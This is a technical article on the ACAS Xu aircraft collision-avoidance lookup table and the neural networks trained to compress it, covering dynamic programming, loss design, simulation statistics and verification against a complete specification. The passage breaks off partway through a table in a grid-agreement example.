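# The ACAS Xu neural networks: verifying a learned system against a complete lookup table

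## The collision-avoidance table and the problem of its size

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu) gives an unmanned aircraft an instruction, such as to turn left at a given rate, when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its designers computed the best instruction in advance for millions of possible encounters and stored the results in a lookup table, which the system consults in flight. The table fills several gigabytes, too much for most of the computers that aircraft carry, so researchers have trained small neural networks to reproduce it. Those networks became a common test case for methods that prove facts about neural networks. They are unusual because anyone who has the table can check a network's output against a reference answer, which most learned systems lack.

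### From hand-written rules to a computed policy

Collision avoidance is the last of several layers that keep aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025), a survey from Stanford and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes the earlier layers. Airspace rules separate traffic in advance (eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes, westbound at even ones), and controllers, or pilots watching for other aircraft, deal with conflicts as they develop. A collision-avoidance system acts mainly in the final minute before a possible collision. It operates independently of air traffic control so that an error in air traffic control does not disable it too. The literature calls the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder.

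Airliners today carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Two mid-air collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and over Cerritos, California, in 1986, led to the rules that require large aircraft to have such a system. TCAS uses hand-written rules. It projects both flight paths in straight lines, then compares the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance with thresholds. If a manoeuvre is needed, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, chooses the direction that leaves more vertical separation, and picks the mildest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough. Many other rules deal with sensor error and with strengthening or reversing an instruction. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about eight in simulations where one of the two aircraft has it. But engineers find the system hard to improve, because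 changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. TCAS has also produced many nuisance alerts as traffic has grown denser.

ACAS X is the family of systems meant to succeed TCAS. Its designers specify how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome would be, and an optimization works out the instructions. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, chooses among the same climbs and descents as TCAS. The versions for unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu, ACAS sXu and ACAS Xr) have to allow for weaker climb performance, so they use gentler vertical instructions and add horizontal ones (turns). NASA's unmanned aircraft Ikhana flew with ACAS Xu in a successful test in 2014. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that a committee of RTCA, an American body that writes technical standards for aviation, developed the system. The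 research on replacing the table with networks deals mostly with the horizontal instructions.

### Seven inputs and five advisories

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the early version of the horizontal table, to which much later work goes back. Seven variables define an encounter:

- $\rho$, the distance from the ownship to the intruder, in feet
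- $\theta$, the bearing, the angle to the intruder measured from the ownship's heading
- $\psi$, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading
- $v_{own}$, the speed of the ownship
- $v_{int}$, the speed of the intruder
- $\tau$, the time in seconds until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- $a_{prev}$, the previous advisory

Distance, angles and speeds describe the encounter as seen from above, and $\tau$ adds the vertical dimension in a single number. At $\tau = 0$ the aircraft have no vertical separation left, and only a turn can keep them apart. At $\tau = 60$ they have a minute before they lose vertical separation, and the region in which the table prescribes a strong turn is smaller.

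An advisory is the system's instruction to its own aircraft. The five advisories are clear of conflict (COC), which requires no manoeuvre; weak left and weak right, which are turns at 1.5 degrees per second; and strong left and strong right, which are turns at 3 degrees per second. A strong turn takes a minute to reverse the aircraft's heading. The advisories are meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which in the horizontal plane means a separation of less than 500 feet.

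For the table, the designers allowed each variable only a limited number of values. One combination of such values is a grid point, and at every grid point the table holds a score for each of the five advisories. Writing $Q$ for the score, the rule for choosing an advisory is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; Q(\rho, \theta, \psi, v_{own}, v_{int}, \tau, a_{prev}, a),$$

that is, take the advisory with the highest score. Some later papers store costs and take the lowest, which is the same rule with the sign reversed. A measured encounter rarely falls exactly on a grid point, and in that case the system uses the nearest one. It repeats the choice once a second. Before comparing the scores it also applies some fixed corrections, which the designers call online costs. One of them lowers the scores of COC and the weak turns after a strong turn, so that the system does not end a strong alert too early.

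It may seem wasteful to store five scores when only the winning advisory reaches the aircraft. The system needs them because its sensors are imperfect. From the measurements it computes a set of possible states $s^{(i)}$ with weights $b(s^{(i)})$, and it picks the advisory with the best weighted total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\, Q(s^{(i)}, a).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state with weight 0.6 has scores of −1 for COC and −2 for weak left, while a state with weight 0.4 has −50 and −5. COC scores higher in the likelier state, but its weighted total is −20.6 against −3.2 for weak left, so the aircraft should turn. A table that stored only the best advisory for each state could not produce that answer. It would also be insufficient for encounters with several intruders, because the system combines the scores for each intruder, either by adding them or by considering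 only the worst case.

### How dynamic programming produces the scores

The scores come from a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions in a world that changes step by step. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ one step later, and a reward $R(s, a)$, which for collision avoidance is mostly a penalty. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action. The state therefore includes the previous advisory, so that the model can penalize a switch from left to right in mid-manoeuvre, which the designers want to discourage.

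The score of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, on the assumption that every later choice is the best one available:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

$Q$ appears on both sides of this equation. Dynamic programming deals with this circularity by starting at the end of an encounter, where no decisions remain, and working backwards one step at a time. When the calculation reaches a state, it already has the values of the states that may come next.

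A single step, again with invented numbers, shows how the trade-off between safety and needless alerts gets into the table. Let an NMAC carry a penalty of 100, each second of a weak turn a penalty of 0.5 and each second of a strong turn a penalty of 2. From the state in question, one second of flight leads to one of three situations, and the calculation has already found their best scores: −2 (the intruder moves away), −10 (it holds its course) and −60 (it turns towards the ownship). If the ownship does nothing, let the probabilities be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A weak left turn changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a strong left turn to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Then

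$$Q(\text{COC}) = 0.3(-2) + 0.5(-10) + 0.2(-60) = -17.6$$

$$Q(\text{weak left}) = -0.5 + 0.6(-2) + 0.3(-10) + 0.1(-60) = -10.7$$

$$Q(\text{strong left}) = -2 + 0.7(-2) + 0.2(-10) + 0.1(-60) = -11.4$$

If the right turns score even lower, weak left is the best advisory, and its score of −10.7 becomes the value of this state when the calculation steps back another second. Strong left scores slightly better before the penalties for turning (−9.4 against −10.2), but its larger penalty makes its final score slightly lower. Julian and colleagues report that the best and second-best advisories also have similar scores in many states of the real table, so a small error in approximating the scores can change the advisory.

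The table, which the literature often calls "optimal", is optimal only for the model's probabilities and penalties, and only up to the coarseness of the grid. If real intruders fly differently than the model assumes, or if the penalties don't reflect what matters, dynamic programming will propagate the error to every score that depends on it.

### From hundreds of gigabytes to 120 megabytes

The number of grid points is the product of the number of values for each variable, so it quickly becomes very large with seven variables. Dynamic programming produced a horizontal table of hundreds of gigabytes for the early ACAS Xu. Its designers then made the table about 180 times smaller by removing grid points, mainly where the scores vary smoothly. The reduced table, which Julian and colleagues treat as the original, has 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. At four bytes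 per number it takes up 2.4 GB, which implies about 430 GB before the reduction. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016), the conference paper that first proposed compressing the table with a neural network, mentions a file of 3.23 GB for the uncompressed data, which presumably holds more than the scores.

A few gigabytes is ordinary for a modern computer, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted a version that would run on equipment already in service. No formal limit exists for such equipment, but Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. For comparison, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports that the latest variants of a GE Aerospace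 flight management computer have 512 MB of memory.

The thinned table was still about twenty times too big. Storing each number in two bytes instead of four, which earlier work on ACAS Xa had found harmless, would halve it. For ACAS Xa, engineers had also merged blocks of the table with identical scores, and that was enough for a system that gives only vertical advisories. The horizontal tables are much larger. An attempt to exploit their symmetry (an encounter on the left mirrors one on the right) hurt performance before it shrank them enough.

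### Which table a study uses

"The ACAS Xu table" refers to different tables in different papers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen found that the early prototype too often interrupted an alert with a premature COC. They updated its scores halfway through their study, so their earlier and later simulation results refer to different tables.

RTCA published the standard afterwards, in December 2020, as DO-386, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published it as ED-275. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), a study from the French aerospace institutions ISAE-SUPAERO and ONERA, uses five tables, one for each previous advisory. The paper calls the tables certified and, for the grid, cites a copy of the December 2020 edition of ED-275 licensed to ONERA. The five tables are therefore very probably the standard's horizontal tables.

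The exact size of the standardized tables is a little uncertain. The paper lists 10 values for $\tau$, 12 for each speed, 41 for the distance and 39 for each angle. These multiply to 89.8 million states, which matches the figure of nearly 90 million per table in the text. Each file, however, takes up 944 MB. With five two-byte scores per state, that fits 94.4 million states, exactly the number produced by 39 distances and 41 values for each angle, so the paper may have swapped the two counts. Either way, the tables together hold roughly four times as many states as the prototype. Their total size of 4.7 GB is also consistent with the "at least 4 GiB" of memory that Christensen and colleagues say is needed to embed the system.

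Both tables are difficult for outsiders to obtain, and much research uses open substitutes called HorizontalCAS (HCAS) and VerticalCAS (VCAS). They are simplified imitations of early prototypes of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. HorizontalCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, which removes two of the seven variables. VerticalCAS chooses among nine vertical advisories using the relative altitude, the two vertical rates, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory.

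| Table | States | Scores per state | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early ACAS Xu prototype, horizontal | 120 million | 5 | over 2 GB |
| Five tables of Boniol and colleagues, very probably DO-386 / ED-275 (December 2020) | about 90 million each, 450 million in all | 5 | 944 MB each, 4.7 GB in all |
| HorizontalCAS | 40 × 53,792, about 2.2 million | 5 | about 43 MB at four bytes per score |
| VerticalCAS | 9 × 4,053,465, about 36 million | 9 | about 1.3 GB at four bytes per score |

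The storage figures for the two open systems come from multiplying out their grids. The complete HorizontalCAS table would fit under the 120 MB limit without compression, so a small network for HorizontalCAS demonstrates a method but does not solve the memory problem of the real system. Christensen and colleagues say much the same of their own results. They estimate that covering the standard's full range of speeds and distances, divided as finely as in HorizontalCAS, would turn each set of 53,792 states into about 1.2 billion. This estimate is for a hypothetical fine grid, not the standardized tables, which use only twelve values for each speed.

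A result for one table does not necessarily hold for another. If a network trained on the prototype table always advises a turn in some situation, the standardized table may advise something else there, even if both the network and the table are correct by their own standards.

### ReLU networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, the activation function is $\max(0, x)$, which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The ACAS Xu networks take state variables as inputs and have five output units, one for each advisory's score. Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the outputs are close to the desired scores.

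Since every unit either outputs zero or passes its sum on, the network is piecewise linear: its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. For example, two units can be combined to give $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$, which is 0 up to $x = 0$, rises in a straight line to 1 at $x = 1$, and stays at 1. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers, which is how a fairly small network can follow a complicated table. The linear pieces join without gaps, so the network's scores change continuously with the input, while scores looked up at the nearest grid point jump halfway between neighbouring points. The network's advisory can still change abruptly where one score overtakes another.

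### Requirements-based verification

To get software approved for an aircraft, developers must show that it meets each requirement in its specification. This is called requirements-based verification, and the central standard for it is DO-178C. Developers refine the system's purpose into increasingly detailed requirements until a programmer can write code from them. They derive tests from the requirements and trace the code back to them, which reveals any code without a stated purpose. The TCAS rules suit this process well. A programmer can directly implement a rule that raises an alert when the time to closest approach and the miss distance both fall below given thresholds, and a tester can check it with a few values on either side of each threshold.

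Machine learning usually removes the detailed requirements from this chain. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) describes the difference as one between deduction and induction: programmers of conventional software write the rules that govern its behaviour, while a learning algorithm derives them from data. For example, the developers of a network that finds the runway in a camera image can state its overall purpose, but they cannot break that purpose down into conditions on the brightness of individual pixels. Instead, they have example images with the runway marked by hand, which fix the right output only for those images. A tester can therefore measure how often the network succeeds on a sample, but has no detailed requirements to check it against. ACAS Xu is an exception because its table already lists scores, and with them a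 best advisory, at every grid point.

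## Training networks to reproduce the table

Before turning to neural networks, researchers tried to shrink the 2.4 GB table by more conventional means. In 2016 Julian and colleagues looked for repetition in it with a method they called origami compression. They split the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and new advisory. For every horizontal geometry, they found the lowest score over all values of $\tau$, stored it separately and subtracted it from the scores for that geometry. Many of the 25 resulting tables were nearly identical, some only after a reflection that swaps left and right. Where two differed by less than a chosen tolerance, one table could replace both.

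At the tightest tolerance, 15 of the 25 tables remained. They took up 812.6 MB, and the best advisory changed in only 0.34% of states. At the loosest tolerance, one table remained. It took up 172.7 MB, still more than the 120 MB that would fit existing avionics, and it changed the best advisory in 11.61% of states. It also prescribed the same turns for an intruder a minute from losing vertical separation as for one that had already lost it, so it issued unnecessary alerts.

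For the 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues also considered general methods for fitting or compressing data. Linear regression had a root mean squared error of 17.9, about as large as the standard deviation of the scores, so it was hardly better than predicting the average everywhere. Support vector machines need computing time that grows at least with the square of the number of examples, which rules them out for 120 million states. Image compression formats would save storage but not memory, because the system would have to unpack the data before using them.

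Decision trees did best among these alternatives. A decision tree sends a state through a series of comparisons, such as whether the distance is below 10,000 feet, until the state reaches a leaf, which stores the average scores of all the states that end up there. Larger trees have more leaves and average over fewer states, but they need more storage. With trees of up to 100 MB, the typical error was above 3.0 and the advisory differed from the table's in over 6% of states.

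### One network for the whole table

The first network took all seven state variables as inputs and had five outputs. Its six hidden layers were wide near the inputs and narrower towards the outputs. The network had about 600,000 parameters, one for every thousand scores in the table, and took up 2.4 MB at four bytes per parameter. Training took four days on four graphics processors and went through the entire table 1,200 times.

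Developers of learned systems usually keep some data out of training to test the system on examples it wasn't fitted to. Julian and his co-authors didn't need to do this to measure the fit at the grid points, because they could compare the network with the table at every one. Their error figures therefore have no sampling uncertainty, but they don't cover the inputs between grid points.

The typical error in the scores was 0.923. The network's advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of grid points, or about 2.4 million of the 120 million. The 2016 paper gives 2.07% for its version of the network.

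### Why squared error was not enough

Training requires a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. The usual choice for predicting numerical values is the mean squared error. It penalizes an error of a given size equally whether the predicted score is too high or too low, but the direction of the error matters a great deal for the choice of advisory.

Two networks can have the same squared error and still choose different advisories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the table gives weak left a score of −10 and COC a score of −11, so weak left is the right advisory. One network predicts −10.6 for weak left and −10.4 for COC, so it picks COC and the aircraft does not turn. Another predicts −9.4 for weak left and −11.6 for COC, so it picks weak left. Every prediction is off by 0.6, so both networks have a total squared error of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72.

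The researchers therefore used an asymmetric loss. Let $e_a$ be the predicted score of advisory $a$ minus the table's score. The loss for one state is

$$L = \sum_a c_a\, e_a^2, \qquad c_a = \begin{cases} 4k & \text{if } a \text{ is the best advisory and } e_a < 0,\\ k & \text{if } a \text{ is another advisory and } e_a > 0,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with some $k$ greater than 1. Underestimating the best advisory costs extra, and so does overestimating any of the others. The factor of four compensates for the fact that each state has one best advisory and four others. With $k = 2$ in the example, the network that wrongly picks COC has a loss of 8 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.36 = 3.6, while the loss of the other network stays at 0.72. Training now moves the parameters away from the wrong choice, and any small errors that remain tend to be in the harmless direction.

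Networks trained with the asymmetric loss reproduced the table's turn advisories much more reliably. Among the states where the table prescribes a given turn advisory, a network trained with plain squared error gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time, compared with 90–94% for a network trained with the asymmetric loss. Plain squared error did worse because the best and second-best scores are often nearly tied, and a network can put them in the wrong order even when its average error is low.

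A network trained purely as a classifier, to name only the best advisory, would not supply the scores, which the system needs when its sensors are uncertain. The asymmetric loss is a compromise between classifying and reproducing the scores. It helps preserve the best advisory but does little to preserve the order of the others. In the 2016 network, the ranking of the top two advisories changed in 23.83% of states, and the ranking of all five changed in 37.94%.

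### The first simulations

To see whether these differences matter in flight, Julian and his co-authors simulated 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise, using encounters generated by a statistical model of air traffic. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) describes how MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built such models from the data of 130 radars across the United States. The laboratory counted how often aircraft change their turn rate, vertical rate and speed, given what they are currently doing, and then drew new flight paths at random from the resulting probabilities. Recorded encounters alone would not suffice, because near-collisions are so rare that a test needs millions of cases. The models typically cover the last minute or less before a possible collision and assume that the earlier layers of separation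 have failed. The simulations therefore estimate the risk per encounter, which is far higher than the risk per flight.

The encounters are three-dimensional, so the definition of an NMAC also needs a vertical limit. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) sets this limit at 100 feet. An alert is any advisory other than COC, and a reversal is a switch from one turning direction to the other.

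| Representation | Size | Best advisory changed | P(NMAC) | P(alert) | P(reversal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2.4 GB | – | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.555 | 0.0074 |
| Origami, tolerance 0.0003 | 812.6 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.555 | 0.0074 |
| Origami, tolerance 0.002 | 492.6 MB | 0.36% | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.556 | 0.0077 |
| Origami, tolerance 0.003 | 446.9 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.653 | 0.0068 |
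| Origami, tolerance 0.03 | 172.7 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.626 | 0.0118 |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.531 | 0.0069 |

The network had fewer NMACs, alerts and reversals than the table it imitates. The 2016 paper states that each encounter was weighted by how likely it is to occur, so the number of actual NMACs behind each NMAC probability is unknown. If every encounter had counted equally, the probabilities would correspond to about 232 NMACs for the table and 191 for the network, a difference just at the edge of what chance could produce.

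### Forty-five small networks

Speed was a serious drawback. Looking up a score takes very little computation, but the network has to carry out hundreds of thousands of multiplications. It took about 50 times as long as the table, averaging 0.6 milliseconds per evaluation on a modern computer. The system issues one advisory a second, and each may require many evaluations because the system may have to track up to 30 intruders, consider several possible states for each and look ahead to estimate how long an advisory will last. Five hundred evaluations would take 0.3 seconds on the modern computer, and longer on the older processors in aircraft.

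The researchers first tried pruning, or deleting connections that contribute little. They removed those with the smallest weights, 2% at a time, and retrained the network after each step. Image-recognition networks can lose 90% of their connections this way without getting worse, but the ACAS Xu network's score error and policy error had both doubled by the time 60% were gone. At 80%, its policy had changed drastically. The changes appeared all over the input space because a weight in an early layer affects every output. A network with 60% of its connections removed would not have been much faster either, because a program needs extra steps to keep track of which connections remain.

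Julian and his co-authors got better results by dividing the table and training a separate network for each of 45 combinations of $\tau$ and previous advisory, which left five inputs per network. Each network had six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 parameters. Only one network has to run for a given state, so the array of networks needed 3% less time than the table. Training was also easier, taking about two hours per network and a day for the whole array. However, the networks could no longer interpolate between values of $\tau$. According to Boniol and colleagues, the version most later studies use has 50 units per layer, which gives 13,305 parameters per network and about 599,000 in total.

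### Two corrections to the training data

The first array performed poorly in simulation, and the researchers traced part of the problem to a feature of the table. If the system has already issued a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight on, the designers subtract a penalty from the score of COC. This keeps the system from ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course for a collision. The closest distance follows from the geometry:

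$$d_x = v_{int}\cos\psi - v_{own}, \qquad d_y = v_{int}\sin\psi,$$

$$t = -\,\frac{\rho\cos\theta\, d_x + \rho\sin\theta\, d_y}{d_x^2 + d_y^2},$$

$$d_{\min} = \sqrt{(\rho\cos\theta + t\,d_x)^2 + (\rho\sin\theta + t\,d_y)^2}.$$

Here $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the components of the intruder's velocity relative to the ownship, and $t$ is the time until the aircraft are closest. Suppose an intruder straight ahead is crossing at a right angle, with both aircraft flying at 200 feet per second. At a distance of 5,700 feet, it will miss the ownship by 4,031 feet and the penalty does not apply. At 5,600 feet, it will miss by 3,960 feet and the penalty applies in full.

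Most other penalties spread to neighbouring states during dynamic programming and produce gentle slopes in the scores. This one cannot spread because it depends on the previous advisory. After a single COC, the previous advisory is COC and the penalty disappears. The penalty therefore affects a band of states with sharp edges. Far from the intruder, COC scores are close to zero outside the band and −15 or lower inside it. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate this jump with a very steep slope, which uses up parameters and worsens the fit elsewhere.

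The solution was to remove the penalty from the training data and add it back to the network's output in flight, using the formulas above. The combined system's target scores stay the same, but the network only has to learn the smooth part. Its errors fell even at close range, where the band had not been the main difficulty.

Reversals remained more frequent than expected because of the asymmetric loss. It tends to push the best score up and the others down, which widens the gap between them. The online costs are fixed corrections, so they may then be too small to change the advisory. Suppose that after a strong left turn the table has −3 for COC and −4 for strong left, and that the online cost subtracts 2 from COC. The corrected scores are −5 and −4, so the turn continues. A network that has widened the gap might give −2.6 and −5. The correction lowers COC to −4.6, which is still the higher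 score, so the turn ends too early.

The researchers therefore changed which advisory the loss function treats as best. They applied the online costs to the table's scores and chose the advisory with the best corrected score, which in this example is strong left. The network's target scores did not change, but its errors now tended to favour the advisory that the complete system should issue.

### Ten million encounters

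For the final comparison, the team simulated 10 million encounters. They used the updated table as the reference and a different set of encounters, so the results are not comparable with those of the first simulations. P(split) is the probability that a premature COC interrupts an alert.

| System | P(NMAC) | P(alert) | P(reversal) | P(split) | Relative runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6705 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 | 1 |
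| First array of 45 networks | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5668 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 | 0.97 |
| COC penalty removed from training | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6098 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 | 0.97 |
| Online costs also used in training | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6513 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 | 0.97 |

Each correction brought the networks' results closer to the table's. The first array alerted less often than the table and had 25% more near mid-air collisions. The final array matched or beat the table on every measure except reversals, which were 16% more frequent.

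Is the final array actually safer than the table? If all encounters count equally, the table had about 1,472 NMACs and the final array about 1,451, a difference of 21. A count of rare, independent events varies by roughly its square root, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1472 + 1451} \approx 54.$$

The difference is 0.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The 95% interval runs from 127 fewer NMACs to 85 more, so the array could be anywhere from 9% safer than the table to 6% less safe. The first array's excess of 374 NMACs is 6.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

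This calculation treats the two runs as independent, but the table and the networks probably faced the same encounters. That reduces the noise, because encounters that end the same way for both systems don't affect the difference. Even so, a difference of 21 would be statistically significant only if the outcomes differed in no more than about 115 encounters. The two systems would then share about 1,400 of their NMACs. The paper does not report how many they shared.

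Weights are the other complication. The 2018 paper does not specify whether its 10 million encounters are weighted, though the 1.5 million in the earlier simulations were. With weights $w_i$, the estimated probability and its standard error are approximately

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_{\text{NMACs}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_i}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{\text{NMACs}} w_i^2}}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_i}.$$

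A few NMACs with very large weights would make the result noisier than the simple calculation suggests, but weights can also make it more precise. If dangerous encounters were ten times as common in the sample as in the airspace, each with a tenth of the weight, the table's figure would be based on about 14,720 NMACs. The difference between table and networks would then be 1.2 standard errors, still not significant. Significance would require about 25 times as many NMACs as in the simple calculation.

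The abstract of the 2018 paper claims that the network "improves the safety and efficiency" of the system. For the final array, the figures support only the weaker claim that the network had about as many NMACs as the table. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* also describes the performance as comparable. Julian (2020), in his doctoral thesis *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks*, adds that flight tests also indicated equal performance, but warns that a finite number of simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every scenario. This warning proved justified when Bak and Tran (2022) searched systematically for collisions and concluded, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, that the compressed system was unsafe.

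### What an average agreement rate hides

The agreement rate is the share of grid points at which the network picks the same advisory as the table. For a set of grid points $G$, table scores $Q$ and network scores $\hat Q$, it is

$$A = \frac{1}{|G|}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{s \in G : \arg\max_a \hat Q(s,a) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)\bigr\}\Bigr|.$$

The remainder, $1 - A$, is the policy error. A policy error of 2.02% thus means an agreement rate of 97.98%.

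That sounds high, but most states call for no manoeuvre. If $p$ is the share of COC states, then

$$A = p\,A_{\text{COC}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{turn}}.$$

If $p$ is 0.9, a program that always answers COC would reach 90% agreement but never prevent a collision. With the same $p$, a network that agrees with the table in 99.8% of COC states but only 82% of turn states would reach 98%, about the same as the real network.

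With the asymmetric loss, the network changed 6–10% of the turn advisories, but only 2.02% of advisories across all states. Turn states can therefore make up at most about a third of the table (2.02 / 6 ≈ 0.34), and less if the network also made mistakes in COC states. The error rate in turn states is at least about three times the average. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the small networks with later tables and found agreement of only 57–70% outside the COC states.

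Easy states can raise the average agreement without making the networks any better. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks on an early table for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, and reported agreement in 94.4% of states. The table has ten values of $\tau$, and every entry at the highest, 101 seconds, is COC, so a constant could replace the five networks for that value. If those networks made no errors, agreement in the other nine tenths of the table was 93.8%. The difference is small here, but a designer could raise the average as high as desired by adding more states whose entry is COC.

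Some disagreements also matter more than others. Choosing weak left where COC scores only slightly better in the table counts as one error, as does turning right where only a left turn would avoid the intruder. The thinned grid distorts the average too, because the density of its points does not reflect how often aircraft meet in each situation.

Even agreement at every grid point would not guarantee the same advisory in flight. When the sensors leave several states possible, an advisory that is second best in each state can have the best weighted total across them. The networks often changed the order of the advisories below the top one, and the agreement rate does not measure those changes.

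### Disagreement without a loss of safety

In the first simulations, the large network did better than the table it was trained to imitate. Julian and colleagues attribute this to its behavior between grid points, where the table's scores jump but the network's vary continuously and may be closer to what dynamic programming would have produced on a finer grid. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds before the table did, and the aircraft avoided an NMAC that occurred with the table. In another, the network avoided an NMAC by turning the aircraft in the opposite direction. These examples were selected, and the table must have done better in other encounters, since the totals in the final comparison are so close.

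If this explanation is right, the agreement rate does not measure some of the network's advantage. The network can agree with the table at two neighbouring grid points and still switch from COC to a turn at a different place between them than the table does.

The table compressed with origami also had fewer NMACs than the original. At a tolerance of 0.003, compression changed the best advisory in 5.98% of states, yet NMACs fell by 16% because the table alerted in 65% of encounters instead of 55%. The designers of the original table could have chosen this balance between safety and nuisance alerts themselves by lowering the penalties for turning. The large network's results are harder to explain this way, since it reduced both alerts and NMACs. But the 2016 paper cautions that its encounters focus on near misses. Alerting earlier often causes more unnecessary alerts, which a broader sample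 of traffic might reveal.

The policy error does not reliably predict collision risk. Origami compression changed almost twice as many advisories at a tolerance of 0.03 as at 0.003, but the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) at 0.03 was practically the same as with the original table. A disagreement with the table may cause a collision, prevent one or make no difference, depending on where it occurs and which advisories follow.

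## Full agreement with the table as a requirement

Developers can require full agreement with the table, so they don't have to judge which disagreements are dangerous. Christensen and colleagues make this the main functional requirement for their system. Its advisory must match the table's at every state in the discretized input space, so a network with 99.9% agreement would fail.

### What makes a specification complete

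A complete specification fixes the acceptable output for every permitted input. If $X$ is the set of permitted inputs and $A(x)$ the set of acceptable outputs for input $x$, then a system $f$ is correct when

$$f(x) \in A(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

For ACAS Xu, $X$ can be the set of grid points, and $A(x)$ then contains only the best-scoring advisory, or advisories if there is a tie.

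Most learned systems can only be held to a weaker requirement than full agreement with a table. A test set specifies the right output for only a sample of inputs. A performance target, such as 98% correct advisories, applies to all inputs but only on average, so no single wrong advisory violates it. Properties, such as "always turn when an intruder is close and straight ahead", can cover whole regions of the input space, but a list of them usually leaves most inputs unconstrained. One well-known property of the ACAS Xu networks requires a strong left turn in certain encounters with a nearby intruder, even if the previous advisory was weak right. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, trained a network on a table with 860,672 states. Only 60 of them meet the conditions of this property, so a network could satisfy it and give the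 wrong advisory in all the others.

The ACAS Xu table is complete because dynamic programming computes scores for every state in its model, and the thinned grid still has an entry for every combination of its values. This completeness does not establish that the entries are correct. The grid also has outer limits. Bak and Tran take the prototype's operating range from its networks' training data and give a maximum distance of 60,760 feet, beyond which the advisory is always COC.

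Such a table serves as the training data, the test data and the specification. Overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones, is not a concern on the grid, because there are no new examples there. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, de Grancey and colleagues even encourage overfitting, because it brings the network closer to the table. Christensen and colleagues stop training early if 1,000 passes through the data bring no improvement, but only to save computing time.

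They also conclude that their complete system, which corrects the network's remaining errors, has no generalization gap on the grid. This gap is the difference between a system's error in use and its error on the training data. For a network that still makes errors, the claim would need a qualification. Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of real encounters' states that are closest to grid point $s$. The error in use, with inputs rounded to the grid, is

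$$E_\mu = \sum_{s} \mu(s)\, \mathbf{1}[\text{network and table disagree at } s],$$

while the policy error gives every grid point the same weight. If there are no disagreements at all, both errors are zero, whatever the traffic looks like.

### Grid-point agreement and box agreement

Grid-point agreement means that the network and the table have the same advisory at every grid point. A small example shows what this leaves open. Suppose that the distance $r$ is the only input and that the only advisories are "turn" and COC. A ReLU network computes

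$$d(r) = (r - 1.2) - 4\max(0, r - 2) + 8\max(0, r - 2.5),$$

which represents the score of COC minus the score of turning. The advisory is therefore COC when $d(r)$ is positive.

| Grid point $r$ | Table's advisory | $d(r)$ | Network's advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | turn | −1.2 | turn |
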